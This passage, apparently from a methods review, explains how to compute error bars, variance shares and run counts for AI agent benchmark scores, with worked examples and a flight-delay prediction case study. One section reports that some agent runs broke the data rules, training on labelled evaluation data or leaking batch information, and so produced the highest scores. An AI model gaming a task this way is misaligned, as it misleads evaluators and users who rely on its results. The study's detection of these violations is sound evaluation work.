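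The interval still supports the benchmark's main finding, because even with a success rate of 22.5%, the best agent would fail to reproduce more than three-quarters of such papers. A few dozen tasks can often show that an agent is far from dependable, but they cannot show whether its success rate is 10% or 20%.

### Miller's advice and the case against it

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that evaluators should stop using the normal approximation based on the central limit theorem (CLT) on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. They agree with Miller that evaluations need error bars but disagree about how to calculate them.

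To test the methods, they chose 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 sets of results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate. The normal interval contained it far less often than intended on small benchmarks, and still only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the target at every size.

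Miller could reply that the method was meant for larger evaluations. It assumes a large number of questions, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. Few research-code benchmarks can be that large. Wu and colleagues needed about ten hours of doctoral-level work to build and check each PaperBenchX task, so 1,000 tasks would take around 10,000 hours.

The choice of formula makes little practical difference for GPT-6-Astra's 13 out of 93. The normal interval runs from 6.9% to 21.0%, about 1.5 points lower than the Wilson interval, but both are 14 points wide and lead to the same conclusions. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal method is usually good enough when its assumptions hold. But they argue that nobody can say in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to calculate and do no worse on large benchmarks. These are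 good reasons to use the alternatives by default, even when the benefit is small.

Others object to Bayesian intervals because the result depends on the choice of prior. Bowyer and colleagues used a prior that favors no particular rate. They also simulated agents that were mostly very good or very bad, contrary to this prior, and found that the Bayesian intervals' coverage was generally still at least as good as the normal method's. For a single success rate, an evaluator can use the Wilson interval, which doesn't require a prior.

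*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for a single success rate, based on separate simulations with 15 to 100 items. Both sets of simulations also give evidence against using the bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples from the observed results and measures how much their averages vary. If all 20 observed results are successes, every new sample will be too, so the bootstrap gives an interval of zero width, as the normal interval does. Arawjo advises against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 items.

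The bigger problem may be that most evaluators report no interval at all. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

### Tasks that share a source

These intervals all treat the tasks as independent random draws. Milletarì and Kundu stress that this is an assumption, because designers often choose tasks deliberately. No formula can correct for an unrepresentative selection, so an ARE-bench interval, for example, applies to requests of medium or high difficulty and not to the mix of requests a researcher makes on a typical day.

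Some tasks also come from the same source. If an agent cannot build a particular program, it may fail every task that uses it, so 20 tasks from one program provide less information than 20 tasks from different ones. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect. If each source supplies $V$ tasks, and results from the same source have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the score grows by a factor of

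$$1+(V-1)\rho$$

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026; not the Qiu who is PRBench's lead author) tested how well this works for language-model evaluations. Qiu took repeated samples of 40 tasks from the results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, the general software benchmark. The standard deviation of the score was 7.1 points when the tasks came from all 12 projects at random, and 9.0 points when 20 came from each of two projects. The 40 tasks from two projects gave a score about as precise as 26 random tasks would. The effect was much larger in a mathematics benchmark where many problems are variants of one template. With 100 problems from ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score just 51% of the time.

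Tasks in research-code benchmarks often share sources too. ScienceIDE's 85 tasks come from five simulation programs, an average of 17 each. If results on tasks from the same program had a correlation of 0.037, Qiu's estimate for SWE-bench, the 85 tasks would give about as much information as 53 independent ones. The correlation for scientific programs could easily be higher or lower, and five programs are too few to measure it well.

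### Chance winners in small groups

Evaluators often divide a benchmark by stage, field and model, which helps them see where each agent does well. But every division leaves fewer tasks in each group and adds comparisons that can mislead by chance.

Suppose a field has eight tasks, and ten equally good agents each have a 50% chance of success on every task. If their results are independent, the best of the ten will solve at least six of the eight tasks in 79% of such fields. A table would then show a top score of 75% or more, although every agent's true success rate is 50%. Real agents tend to succeed on the same easy tasks, which makes these lucky leads smaller, but some agent will still come first or tie for first.

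PaperBenchX averages about eight tasks per research area. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-6-Astra has the highest partial score in six of the 12 areas, while Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 each lead in three. The three strongest agents probably did not take all 12 areas by luck, but luck could explain how the areas are split among them. If each of the three had an equal chance of winning each area, one of them would lead in at least six areas 53% of the time. A lead in chemistry is therefore a poor reason for a chemist to choose one of these agents over the other two.

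Some differences between models on ARE-bench are equally fragile. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash leads the data and environment stage with 19 tasks out of 20, and GPT-6.1-Sol is next with 18. Qwen3.8-Max is second on writing by one task out of 31, and Kimi-K3 is third on code by an average of less than one task out of 32. The largest gap, on execution, is more convincing because the Wilson intervals don't overlap. GPT-6.1-Sol passed about 25 of 33 tasks per round (59% to 87%), while Qwen3.8-27B passed 13 (25% to 56%).

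Testing each difference for statistical significance does not solve the problem. At the usual 5% threshold, two equally good agents will appear to differ one time in twenty. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair in 12 areas takes 540 tests. If all ten agents were equally good, about 27 of the differences would still appear significant.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 45 comparisons, the threshold becomes about 0.1% and each interval becomes two-thirds wider. Restoring the original width would take nearly three times as many tasks. Arawjo considers this correction too strict when agents attempt the same tasks, because the comparisons are then strongly related. The Romano–Wolf procedure accounts for this and performed well in simulations by Arawjo, who recommends it only for 30 items or more. ARE-bench's data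 and environment stage (20 tasks) and its survey stage (26) are below that minimum.

Arawjo's software reports no statistics for groups of fewer than 15 items. Every field in PRBench is smaller than that, as is the average research area in PaperBenchX. For groups this small, evaluators can list which tasks each agent completed, which gives readers something to investigate without implying that the percentages can rank the agents.

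## How do tasks and repeated runs each add to the uncertainty?

The choice of tasks and run-to-run variation both make a benchmark score uncertain. Milletarì and Kundu derive a formula for how much each contributes.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose an evaluator picks $M$ tasks at random from a large population and runs an agent $N$ times on each. The agent's true chance of success on task $i$, $p_i$, is the same on every run.

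Take a single task to begin with. Each run gives 1 for a success or 0 for a failure, and the variance of that result (the square of its standard deviation) is $p_i(1-p_i)$. This is zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the agent's chance is 50%. Averaging $N$ independent runs divides the variance by $N$, so the success rate observed on this task has a variance of

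$$\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{N}$$

The tasks are also drawn at random, and some are easier for the agent than others. Let $v$ be the variance of the true chances $p_i$ across the population of tasks, and let $q$ be the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. By the law of total variance, the success rate observed over $N$ runs of a randomly picked task has a variance of $v + q/N$, where $v$ is the variance between tasks and $q/N$ is the average variance within a task.

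The benchmark score is the average of $M$ such rates. If the evaluator picked the tasks independently, averaging divides the variance by $M$:

$$\text{variance of the score} = \frac{v}{M}+\frac{q}{NM}$$

The standard error is the square root of this sum. More runs per task increase $N$, which reduces only the $q$ term. Running a task again improves the estimate of the agent's chance of success on that task, but doesn't show how the agent would do on tasks outside the benchmark. Adding tasks increases $M$, which reduces both terms.

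An example from Milletarì and Kundu makes $v$ and $q$ concrete. An agent has a 20% chance of success on three-quarters of all tasks and an 80% chance on the rest, so its mean success rate is 35%. The variance between tasks is

$$v = 0.75\,(0.20-0.35)^2 + 0.25\,(0.80-0.35)^2 = 0.0675$$

and $q$ is 0.16, because $0.2\times0.8$ and $0.8\times0.2$ are equal. Together they make 0.2275, which is also $0.35\times0.65$. This holds in general. If the mean success rate is $\mu$, then $v+q=\mu(1-\mu)$, so an evaluator who knows the mean and $q$ can work out $v$.

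With one run per task, the formula reduces to $\mu(1-\mu)/M$, the variance used in the ordinary interval for a single rate. That interval therefore covers the uncertainty from both tasks and runs, although one run per task is not enough to estimate the two separately.

Two sets of tasks can have the same average score but quite different shares of variance from tasks and from repeated runs. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, gives an example from general question answering. A group of language models averaged about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table questions, the models were more consistent across repeated attempts, but their success varied more between questions.

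### Treating 400 runs as 400 tasks

Milletarì and Kundu simulated a benchmark of 20 tasks, giving each task a random chance of success between 0% and 100% and running it 20 times. The score was 48.3%, with a correct standard error of 7.3 percentage points. An evaluator who treated all 400 runs as separate tasks would get the same score but a standard error of only 2.5 points, and the 95% interval would shrink from 34–63% to 43–53%.

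The gap between the pooled and correct standard errors grows as the evaluator adds runs. With 100 runs of each of the 20 tasks, the pooled calculation would give a standard error of about 1.1 points, but the correct value for this simulated population could not fall below 6.5 points with any number of runs.

An evaluator can avoid the mistake by averaging the runs of each task, then calculating the standard deviation of the $M$ task averages and dividing it by $\sqrt{M}$. The spread of those averages already includes both $v$ and $q/N$, so the evaluator doesn't need to estimate them separately. The same method works for partial scores.

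A paper can give the wrong formula for its confidence intervals even when it calculates them correctly. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues ran GPT-5 with web search 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, the general assistant benchmark, and it averaged 44.2%. The paper's formula pools all the runs, which would give a margin of about 2.4 points to either side. The interval they report, from 28.1% to 60.4%, is nearly seven times as wide and matches a calculation by task.

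Pooling can also make an interval too wide, depending on what the interval is for. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 general coding tasks four times in each of two separate sessions. It solved 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in the other. Over all eight attempts, it never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. The pooled formula gives a standard error of 1.75 points. This is too large for predicting the score on a repeat of the same 128 tasks, because the variation within tasks implies that the score should vary by about 1.0 point between sessions. It is too small for predicting the agent's success rate on coding tasks of this kind in general, for which the same results imply a standard error of about 3.0 points.

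### Seventy-five tasks and three runs

A more realistic case for research code has 75 tasks and three runs of each, as on ARE-bench, and an average success rate of 40%. For $q$, one can use 0.093, the value implied by the share of ScienceIDE tasks on which agents had mixed results. The variance between tasks is then

$$v = 0.40\times0.60-0.093=0.147$$

and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.147}{75}+\frac{0.093}{3\times75}}=\sqrt{0.00196+0.00041}\approx0.049$$

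or 4.9 percentage points. With unlimited runs, the standard error would still be 4.4 points, because the agent would have attempted only 75 tasks. Run-to-run variation alone accounts for 2.0 points. (The two figures do not add up to 4.9 because variances add, not standard errors.)

The 95% interval for similar tasks is about 30% to 50%. An evaluator who counted only run-to-run variation would report 36% to 44%, and one who pooled the 225 runs would report 34% to 46%.

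The values of $v$ and $q$ will differ between agents and benchmarks, and ScienceIDE's tasks are harder than most. Their relative size depends on how often an agent both succeeds and fails at the same task. In *cua-speedrun*, the agent nearly always repeated its result on general computer-use tasks, so $q$ is only about 0.008. Running each of the 50 tasks five times instead of once reduces the standard error from about 4.7 points to 4.6.

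*AgentLens* (2026), a general coding evaluation, is close to the opposite case. It repeated 32 test cases five times with GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen because its results were likely to vary. The agent passed a formal check every time on 15 cases, failed it every time on one, and had mixed results on the other 16. That puts $q$ between 0.10 and 0.15. Five runs instead of one would reduce the run-to-run part of the standard error from about 6 points to about 3, so repetition is much more worthwhile here.

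Evaluators often estimate run-to-run variation from the spread of a few overall scores, which discards most of the information in the runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated 100 questions with five runs each and compared this method with one that uses the variation within each question. Both methods are right on average, but the estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the other.

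This helps explain the erratic standard deviations on ARE-bench, each of which comes from only three overall scores. For independent luck on each task to produce GPT-6.1-Sol's standard deviation of 5.39 points, $q$ would have to be about 0.218. At a success rate of 66.2%, $q$ can be at most 0.224, and it reaches that only if every task is equally difficult. More likely, the three scores happened to be far apart, or something affected many tasks in the same round. Lin and colleagues could get a much steadier estimate from the same runs by calculating the variation within each of the 75 tasks.

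### Spending a fixed budget

If an evaluator can afford a total of $B=NM$ runs, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{v}{M}+\frac{q}{B}$$

The part that contains $q$ is now fixed, and only the number of tasks matters. The most precise estimate therefore comes from as many tasks as possible with one run of each. With the values from the example above, 225 runs give the following standard errors:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error (points) |
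|---|---|---|
| 225 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 75 | 3 | 4.9 |
| 45 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 15 | 15 | 10.1 |

Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They calculate that if $v$ is five times $q$ and the total is fixed at 400 runs, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. The ratio of $v$ to $q$ was lower than five in all their own experiments, but the result hardly depends on it. If $v$ and $q$ were equal, the standard error would still be 65% lower.

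For someone using an existing benchmark, this means running every task once before running any task twice. To save money, researchers sometimes run a small subset of the tasks many times instead. The resulting estimate is precise for that subset but poor for the other tasks.

People who build benchmarks face a different calculation, because a new task can cost far more than another run. If each task costs $a$ to write and check, and each run costs $b$, the most precise result for the money comes from

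$$N=\sqrt{\frac{a\,q}{b\,v}}$$

runs per task. With the same values of $v$ and $q$, this is about 2.5 if a task costs as much as ten runs, and about 8 if it costs as much as 100. PaperBenchX's tasks are slow to build, so several runs of each could be sensible if the runs are cheap. Long GPU experiments would favor fewer.

Besides making the average more precise, repeating tasks lets an evaluator measure consistency, which requires at least two runs per task. To plan how many runs to use, an evaluator can first run a small pilot twice. The share of tasks on which the two runs disagree estimates $2q$, and a share near zero suggests that further repetition would add little.

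### The benchmark itself or research work in general?

Whether to include $v/M$ depends on what the score is meant to describe. NIST uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a benchmark's own questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance on the wider population of similar questions. In the example with 75 tasks, the standard error is 2.0 points for benchmark accuracy and 4.9 points for generalized accuracy, which includes $v/M$.

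Benchmark accuracy can be useful in itself. A team converting 75 old analysis scripts to a new programming language doesn't need to generalize to other scripts. A developer who runs the same tests after every software update wants to know whether a lower score reflects the update or luck. Estimating benchmark accuracy also requires no assumption about how the tasks represent a larger population.

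Wang thinks it rarely makes sense to count only run-to-run variation. It does if the goal is to memorize a published set of questions, as for a driving test, or to solve particular open problems, but most people use a benchmark to learn about an underlying ability. Wang imagines two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, where each repeats its own answers on every run. One gets 50 right and the other 52. The second is certainly better on those 100 questions, but with another 100 questions each model's total would typically shift by about five, so the result is weak evidence that the second is better in general.

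For this reason, Wang calls the confidence intervals of Terminal-Bench incorrect. The benchmark has fewer than 100 command-line tasks, and its developers based the intervals on run-to-run variation alone. These narrow intervals are valid for benchmark accuracy, as in "the agent solved about 40% of these tasks". The mistake is using them to support a wider claim, such as "the agent can do about 40% of research-code tasks", which needs the wide interval.

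Published papers use both kinds of error. *RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark of data-driven scientific research, reports a score of 0.5053 ± 0.0058 for one agent and states that the second number is a standard error from repeated runs only. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents tune the settings of 30 machine-learning experiments. It reports the standard deviation between three repetitions for agents run on the researchers' own machines, but one of its graphs shows standard errors across tasks.

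Error estimates based only on repeated runs tend to look reassuringly small because luck on individual tasks averages out. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, the same agent's reward on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, but its overall score varied by only 0.6 to 3.9 points between rounds.

The standard errors in this section are for a single agent's score, not for the gap between two agents, because much of the effect of task difficulty cancels out when both agents attempt the same tasks.

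### Tasks that nobody drew at random

The wider interval assumes that tasks are a random sample, but benchmark developers usually choose them deliberately, so the interval can be far too narrow. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of hard requests and 80% of easy ones, and researchers make equal numbers of each, so its success rate in daily use is 60%. A benchmark of 75 hard requests would probably give an interval of about 30% to 50%, and adding more hard requests would not move it towards 60%.

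*FLYAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) is a real example from research curation, which involves reading papers rather than writing code. An agent receives the name of a fruit-fly gene and has to collect facts about it from 16,898 papers. The researchers started with the roughly 17,000 protein-coding genes in a public database, narrowed them to 314 that were well documented in those papers, and kept the 100 with the most facts an agent could recover. A confidence interval based on those 100 genes cannot describe performance on obscure genes, because the selection deliberately left them out.

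Deliberate selection can also make the usual interval somewhat too wide. If developers spread tasks evenly across fields that differ in difficulty, the score will vary less between selections than it would with random draws. But the interval still covers only chance variation, so readers have to compare the benchmark's selection rules with the work they have in mind.

### Resampling tasks, papers and repositories

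The formula is convenient for simple averages. For more complicated scores, evaluators can estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks. From a benchmark of 75 tasks, a program draws 75 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs of each task it draws. It calculates the score for this new set, repeats the process thousands of times, and uses the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. Drawing individual runs instead of tasks would reproduce the pooling error. (This does not cure the bootstrap's weakness on small benchmarks.)

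Tasks that share a source should stay together for the same reason. On SocSci-Repro-Bench, for example, the program should draw whole papers, each with all its questions and runs.

Zhang and colleagues do this with genes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered 59.7% of known facts about the genes' functions, with a 95% margin of 5.7 points. Treating the 770 facts as independent would give a margin of at most 3.5 points. Facts about the same gene are correlated, partly because a failed run scores zero on all of them. Zhang and colleagues caution that these are not intervals for repeated runs. The intervals do include chance variation within each run, because it adds to the differences between genes, but they leave out changes that affect all genes at once, such as a provider's update to the model.

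Milletarì and Kundu note that their formula extends to further levels in the same way. Suppose $C$ papers supply $K$ tasks each, and let $u$ be the variance between papers and $w$ the variance between tasks from the same paper. The variance of the score is then

$$\frac{u}{C}+\frac{w}{CK}+\frac{q}{CKN}$$

If the 75 tasks in the earlier example came from 15 papers, and a third of the variance between tasks was due to differences between papers, the standard error would rise from 4.9 points to 7.1. Adding runs, or adding tasks from the same papers, would not reduce the term containing $u$, which reflects the differences between papers.

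Using one task per source avoids some of this problem. AgentHPOBench takes its 30 tasks from 30 separate repositories, but they are still not fully independent. Two tasks involve forecasting the same series of measurements, ETTm2, and two others use the same set of mathematics problems.

Resampling by source also needs enough sources. With ScienceIDE's five simulation programs, only 126 different samples are possible. The interval would depend heavily on one or two unusual programs, so showing the results for each program separately is more informative.

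### The intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting the balance between the two sources of variance as a single number, the intraclass correlation (ICC):

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{v}{v+q}$$

It is 1 if the agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task, and 0 if it has the same chance of success on every task. It is also the correlation between two runs at the same task. The variance of the score can therefore be written as

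$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{NM}\,\bigl[1+(N-1)\,\text{ICC}\bigr]$$

The expression before the brackets is the pooled variance, and the brackets contain the design effect, applied here to runs of one task instead of tasks from one source. In the example with 75 tasks and three runs, the ICC is 0.61 and the design effect is 2.2, so the 225 runs give about as much precision as 101 separate tasks run once each.

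Mustahsan and colleagues measured the ICC on general question-answering tasks, not on research code. The table gives their GAIA results for two models that had web search, based on 64 runs of each question.

| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-4o accuracy (%) | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 accuracy (%) | GPT-5 ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 53 | 22.7 | 0.56 | 62.3 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 86 | 23.2 | 0.66 | 54.2 | 0.75 |
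| 3 (hardest) | 26 | 6.6 | 0.30 | 44.2 | 0.63 |

On 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents, the ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight set-ups. GPT-5 with search had the highest accuracy (77.3%) and the lowest ICC.

A higher ICC does not always mean a more consistent agent, because the ICC also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. Mustahsan and colleagues treat a higher ICC as a sign of consistency and describe GPT-5's improvement on GAIA's hardest questions as a gain in both accuracy and consistency. But their variance figures imply that two runs by GPT-4o at the same hard question would disagree about 9% of the time, compared with 19% for GPT-5. GPT-4o was more predictable because it nearly always failed, and its ICC was lower because its results varied so little between questions. An agent with a 95% chance of success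 on every task would have an ICC of 0, although most researchers would consider it fairly dependable. The ICC is therefore better for planning the number of runs than for ranking agents by consistency, which $q$ measures more directly.

ICC estimates from a few runs also tend to be too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimated ICC fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 runs for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex ones. Most of the fall, however, comes from their method, which estimates $v$ as the variance of the observed task averages. That variance also includes $q/N$ from random variation between runs. Subtracting $q/N$ corrects this, so an evaluator with only three runs per task can still make a fair estimate of $v$ if the benchmark has enough tasks.

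## How many runs does it take to tell two agents apart?

A comparison of two agents can show a difference that does not exist or miss one that does. The usual 5% significance threshold limits how often two equally good agents appear to differ. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%.

### The run-count formula

Suppose two agents each make $n$ runs, and each agent's scores have a standard deviation of sd. The difference between their averages then has a standard error of $\text{sd}\sqrt{2/n}$. At the 5% threshold, an evaluator reports a difference if the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap scatters around the true one, so a true gap of exactly that size would pass the test only half the time. To pass 80% of the time, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total:

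$$\text{gap}=2.80\,\text{sd}\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}},\qquad n=\frac{2\times2.80^2\,\text{sd}^2}{\text{gap}^2}\approx\frac{16\,\text{sd}^2}{\text{gap}^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs per agent. Halving the gap quadruples it.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs' overall scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 general software tasks. Detecting a 2-point gap between agents therefore takes $16\times1.5^2/2^2=9$ runs per agent, and a 1-point gap takes 36. Each run covers the whole benchmark, so 36 runs require 18,000 task attempts per agent. Raising the power to 95% increases the number of runs needed to detect a 2-point gap from 9 to 15.

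The formula covers only run-to-run variation, not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. It also assumes the evaluator knows the standard deviation, but two or three runs give a poor estimate of it.

When agents differ greatly, a few passes are enough to tell them apart. In *Accelerate Bench*, the program-optimisation benchmark, Hy4-Preview averaged 35.8% and Hy3 averaged 11.8%, and they came first and last in all three rounds. Grok 4.6 (26.2%) and GLM-5.3-Flash (25.6%) swapped places between rounds. Detecting a gap that small would take roughly 300 passes, according to the formula, with standard deviations like theirs.

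Many published improvements are also small for the number of runs behind them. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) examined methods that improve an agent by rewriting its prompts, stored skills or scaffold, tested mostly on general agent benchmarks. Across 171 results from nine papers, the new method's median lead over its strongest competitor was 3.4 points, and none came with a variance estimate. Detecting a lead of that size on Terminal-Bench would take about 23 independent runs of each method, and detecting a lead of 1.2 points would take 181. With one run each, the highest-scoring of four methods on Terminal-Bench was truly the best only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

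### One machine-learning job, 52 runs per agent

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured how much results vary between runs of a single machine-learning job. The agent receives a working program that trains XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The program uses eight facts about each flight, such as carrier, route and departure time. The agent edits the training code, may run 40 counted experiments, and leaves its best version at the end.

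The program trains on 100,000 flights from 2005. The agent can check its progress on 100,000 flights from 2006, with the correct answers included. The final score is the AUC (area under the curve) on a million other 2006 flights that no agent sees. AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen late flight as more likely to be late than a randomly chosen punctual one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect ranking scores 1, and the original program scores 0.7148.

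The main experiment combined three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models. Each of the six agents attempted the task 52 times with the same data, prompt, computing budget and type of machine. The table lists compliant runs, which obeyed the task's data rules, separately from the total.

| Scaffold and model | Compliant runs (of 52) | Mean AUC, compliant runs | Standard deviation, compliant runs | Mean AUC, all runs |
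|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 52 | 0.7361 | 0.0104 | 0.7361 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 47 | 0.7379 | 0.0112 | 0.7427 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 51 | 0.7400 | 0.0097 | 0.7417 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 52 | 0.7403 | 0.0096 | 0.7403 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 49 | 0.7441 | 0.0109 | 0.7459 |
| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 51 | 0.7456 | 0.0125 | 0.7455 |

The agents' compliant mean AUCs differ by at most 0.0095, while the median standard deviation between runs of the same agent is 0.0107. Runs differ mainly because the agent writes a different program each time. Training and scoring add very little variation. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained delivered programs from scratch, the AUC changed by about 0.0002, and scoring on a million test flights gives a standard error of about 0.0005.

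Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka considered every possible three-run comparison between two scaffolds on the same model. The weaker scaffold came out ahead in 28% to 44% of comparisons, depending on the pair. The widest gap between scaffolds was 0.0053, and comparing three runs of each would detect it only about 9% of the time. With three runs each, the observed gap would have to be about 0.017 to be significant at the 5% level. A significant result in favour of the better scaffold would therefore exaggerate its lead at least threefold.

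By the run-count formula, telling the best scaffold from the worst would take about 113 runs each on GLM-5.3 Flash, where they differ by 0.0039. It would take about 66 on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and 39 on GLM-5.3, a larger model tested afterwards. Even with 52 runs per agent, a comparison can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.006 or more. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka warn that they picked these gaps after seeing the results, so the run counts are probably too low. They advise choosing the number of runs based on the smallest difference that would change a decision.

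Larger effects were easy to see. Every compliant run in the main experiment improved on the original program, by about 0.026 on average. In an earlier experiment with three runs per agent on the same model, the job cost an average of $0.08 with pi and $1.86 with Claude Code at list prices. Most of the gap arose because the model service reused nearly all of pi's repeated input at a discount, but hardly any of Claude Code's.

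### The highest scores came from runs that broke the rules

Ten of the 312 runs broke the data rules, including the seven that scored highest. In five, the agent added the labelled 2006 flights to the training data, and these programs scored from 0.7855 to 0.8293. In the other five, the program calculated features from the whole batch of flights it was predicting, so each prediction depended on the other flights in the batch. These programs scored from 0.7116 to 0.8036. The best run that followed the rules scored 0.7695.

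None of these agents saw the hidden test flights. The rules forbade training on the labelled 2006 flights, but doing so gave the model more data from the same year as the test, so the improvement may be real.

The ten runs barely changed the overall spread between agents, but they changed which scaffold looked best on GLM-5.3 Flash. Hermes leads if all runs count, and OpenCode leads if only compliant runs do. A user who kept the highest-scoring program would also probably have chosen one that broke the rules.

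Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the violations by tracing how each delivered program used labels and batches, then reading the code wherever a trace looked suspicious. A simpler check for a large drop between a run's best evaluation score and its hidden-test score would have missed two runs that trained on the evaluation labels and rejected two compliant ones. Their tracing could still miss kinds of violation they did not anticipate.

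### Three runs can improve a program without ranking the agents

Repeated runs can be useful even when there are too few to rank agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka simulated running an agent several times, rejecting any program that broke the rules, and keeping the one with the best score on the labelled 2006 flights. The median AUC on the hidden test was 0.7412 with one run, 0.7493 with three (a gain of 0.0081, 95% interval 0.0063 to 0.0098), and 0.7548 with ten.

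Going from one run to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 but the 95th by only 0.0076, so repetition mainly protected against a bad run.

This works because choosing among three finished programs only requires an accurate score for each, which 100,000 labelled flights provide. Ranking two agents, by contrast, requires estimating each agent's average over all the programs it might write, and three runs supply only three examples. The policy depends on having a good evaluation set, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka designed it after scoring the runs, so they have not tested it on new ones.

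### A larger model and a later year

In a further experiment, the same three scaffolds ran 52 times each with GLM-5.3 instead of GLM-5.3 Flash. The average AUC rose by 0.0091, with a 95% interval of 0.0066 to 0.0115. This improvement is clear but smaller than the standard deviation between runs, so if each model were run once, Flash would still score higher 28% of the time. At list prices, GLM-5.3 cost about fifteen times as much as Flash.

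The improvement also depended on the scaffold. It was 0.0152 with pi, 0.0067 with Hermes and 0.0055 with OpenCode. The difference between pi and each of the others was statistically significant, but Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had not planned this comparison in advance and describe it as exploratory.

They then retrained the delivered programs and tested them on a million flights from 2007. The average gain over the original program fell from 0.0280 to 0.0092, and 33 of the 446 compliant programs did worse than the original. The original program scored slightly better on 2007 flights than on 2006 ones, so the gain did not shrink because 2007 was a harder year. The agents had tuned their programs on 2006 data, and much of the improvement was specific to that year. The benefit of the larger model shrank to 0.0027, and pi's extra benefit was no longer distinguishable from chance.

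These sizes come from one task and one dataset, so they are not estimates for other research code. An agent might vary much more when it reproduces a physics paper, or much less when it reruns released scripts. No number of runs on this task could show which agent is better across many tasks. The models ran on hosted services that could have changed between runs without any record. The data contain each flight's actual departure time instead of its scheduled one, so the AUC does not measure real forecasting ability, though this does not affect comparisons between runs.

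### Comparing agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same set of tasks, a hard task tends to lower both scores and an easy one tends to raise both. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by calculating the difference between the agents on each task and then averaging those differences. If $A$ and $B$ are the two agents' scores on a task and $M$ is the number of tasks, the variance of the average difference is

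$$\text{Var}(\bar A-\bar B)=\frac{\text{Var}(A)+\text{Var}(B)-2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)}{M}$$

The covariance, $\text{Cov}(A,B)$, is positive if the agents tend to do well on the same tasks. An unpaired analysis leaves it out and so usually overstates the uncertainty. If the two variances are equal, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to the correlation between the scores. In an example with a correlation of 0.5, Miller puts the reduction at one-third, but the formula gives one-half.

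Suppose two agents each attempt 50 tasks once, with these results:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 20 | 9 |
| A fails | 1 | 20 |

Agent A succeeds on 58% of the tasks and agent B on 42%. Each agent's results have a variance of $0.58\times0.42=0.2436$. Both succeed on 40% of the tasks, so the covariance is $0.40-0.58\times0.42=0.1564$. The standard errors of the 16-point gap are

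$$\text{unpaired: }\sqrt{\frac{0.4872}{50}}=0.099,\qquad \text{paired: }\sqrt{\frac{0.4872-0.3128}{50}}=0.059$$

The unpaired 95% interval (−3 to 35 points) includes zero, but the paired interval (4 to 28 points) does not.

Pairing requires that both agents get the same version of each task, with the same grader and limits. It also requires per-task results, which leaderboards often omit. Pairing would not have helped separate the scaffolds in the flight-delay study, because random variation in one agent's runs at a task is unrelated to variation in another's.

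### McNemar's test for pass or fail

For pass-or-fail results with one run per task, the standard paired test is McNemar's. It uses only the tasks on which exactly one agent succeeds. If the agents were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of those tasks, as in a coin toss. In the example there are ten such tasks, and A wins nine. The probability of a split at least that uneven in either direction is

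$$p=2\times\frac{1+10}{2^{10}}=0.021$$

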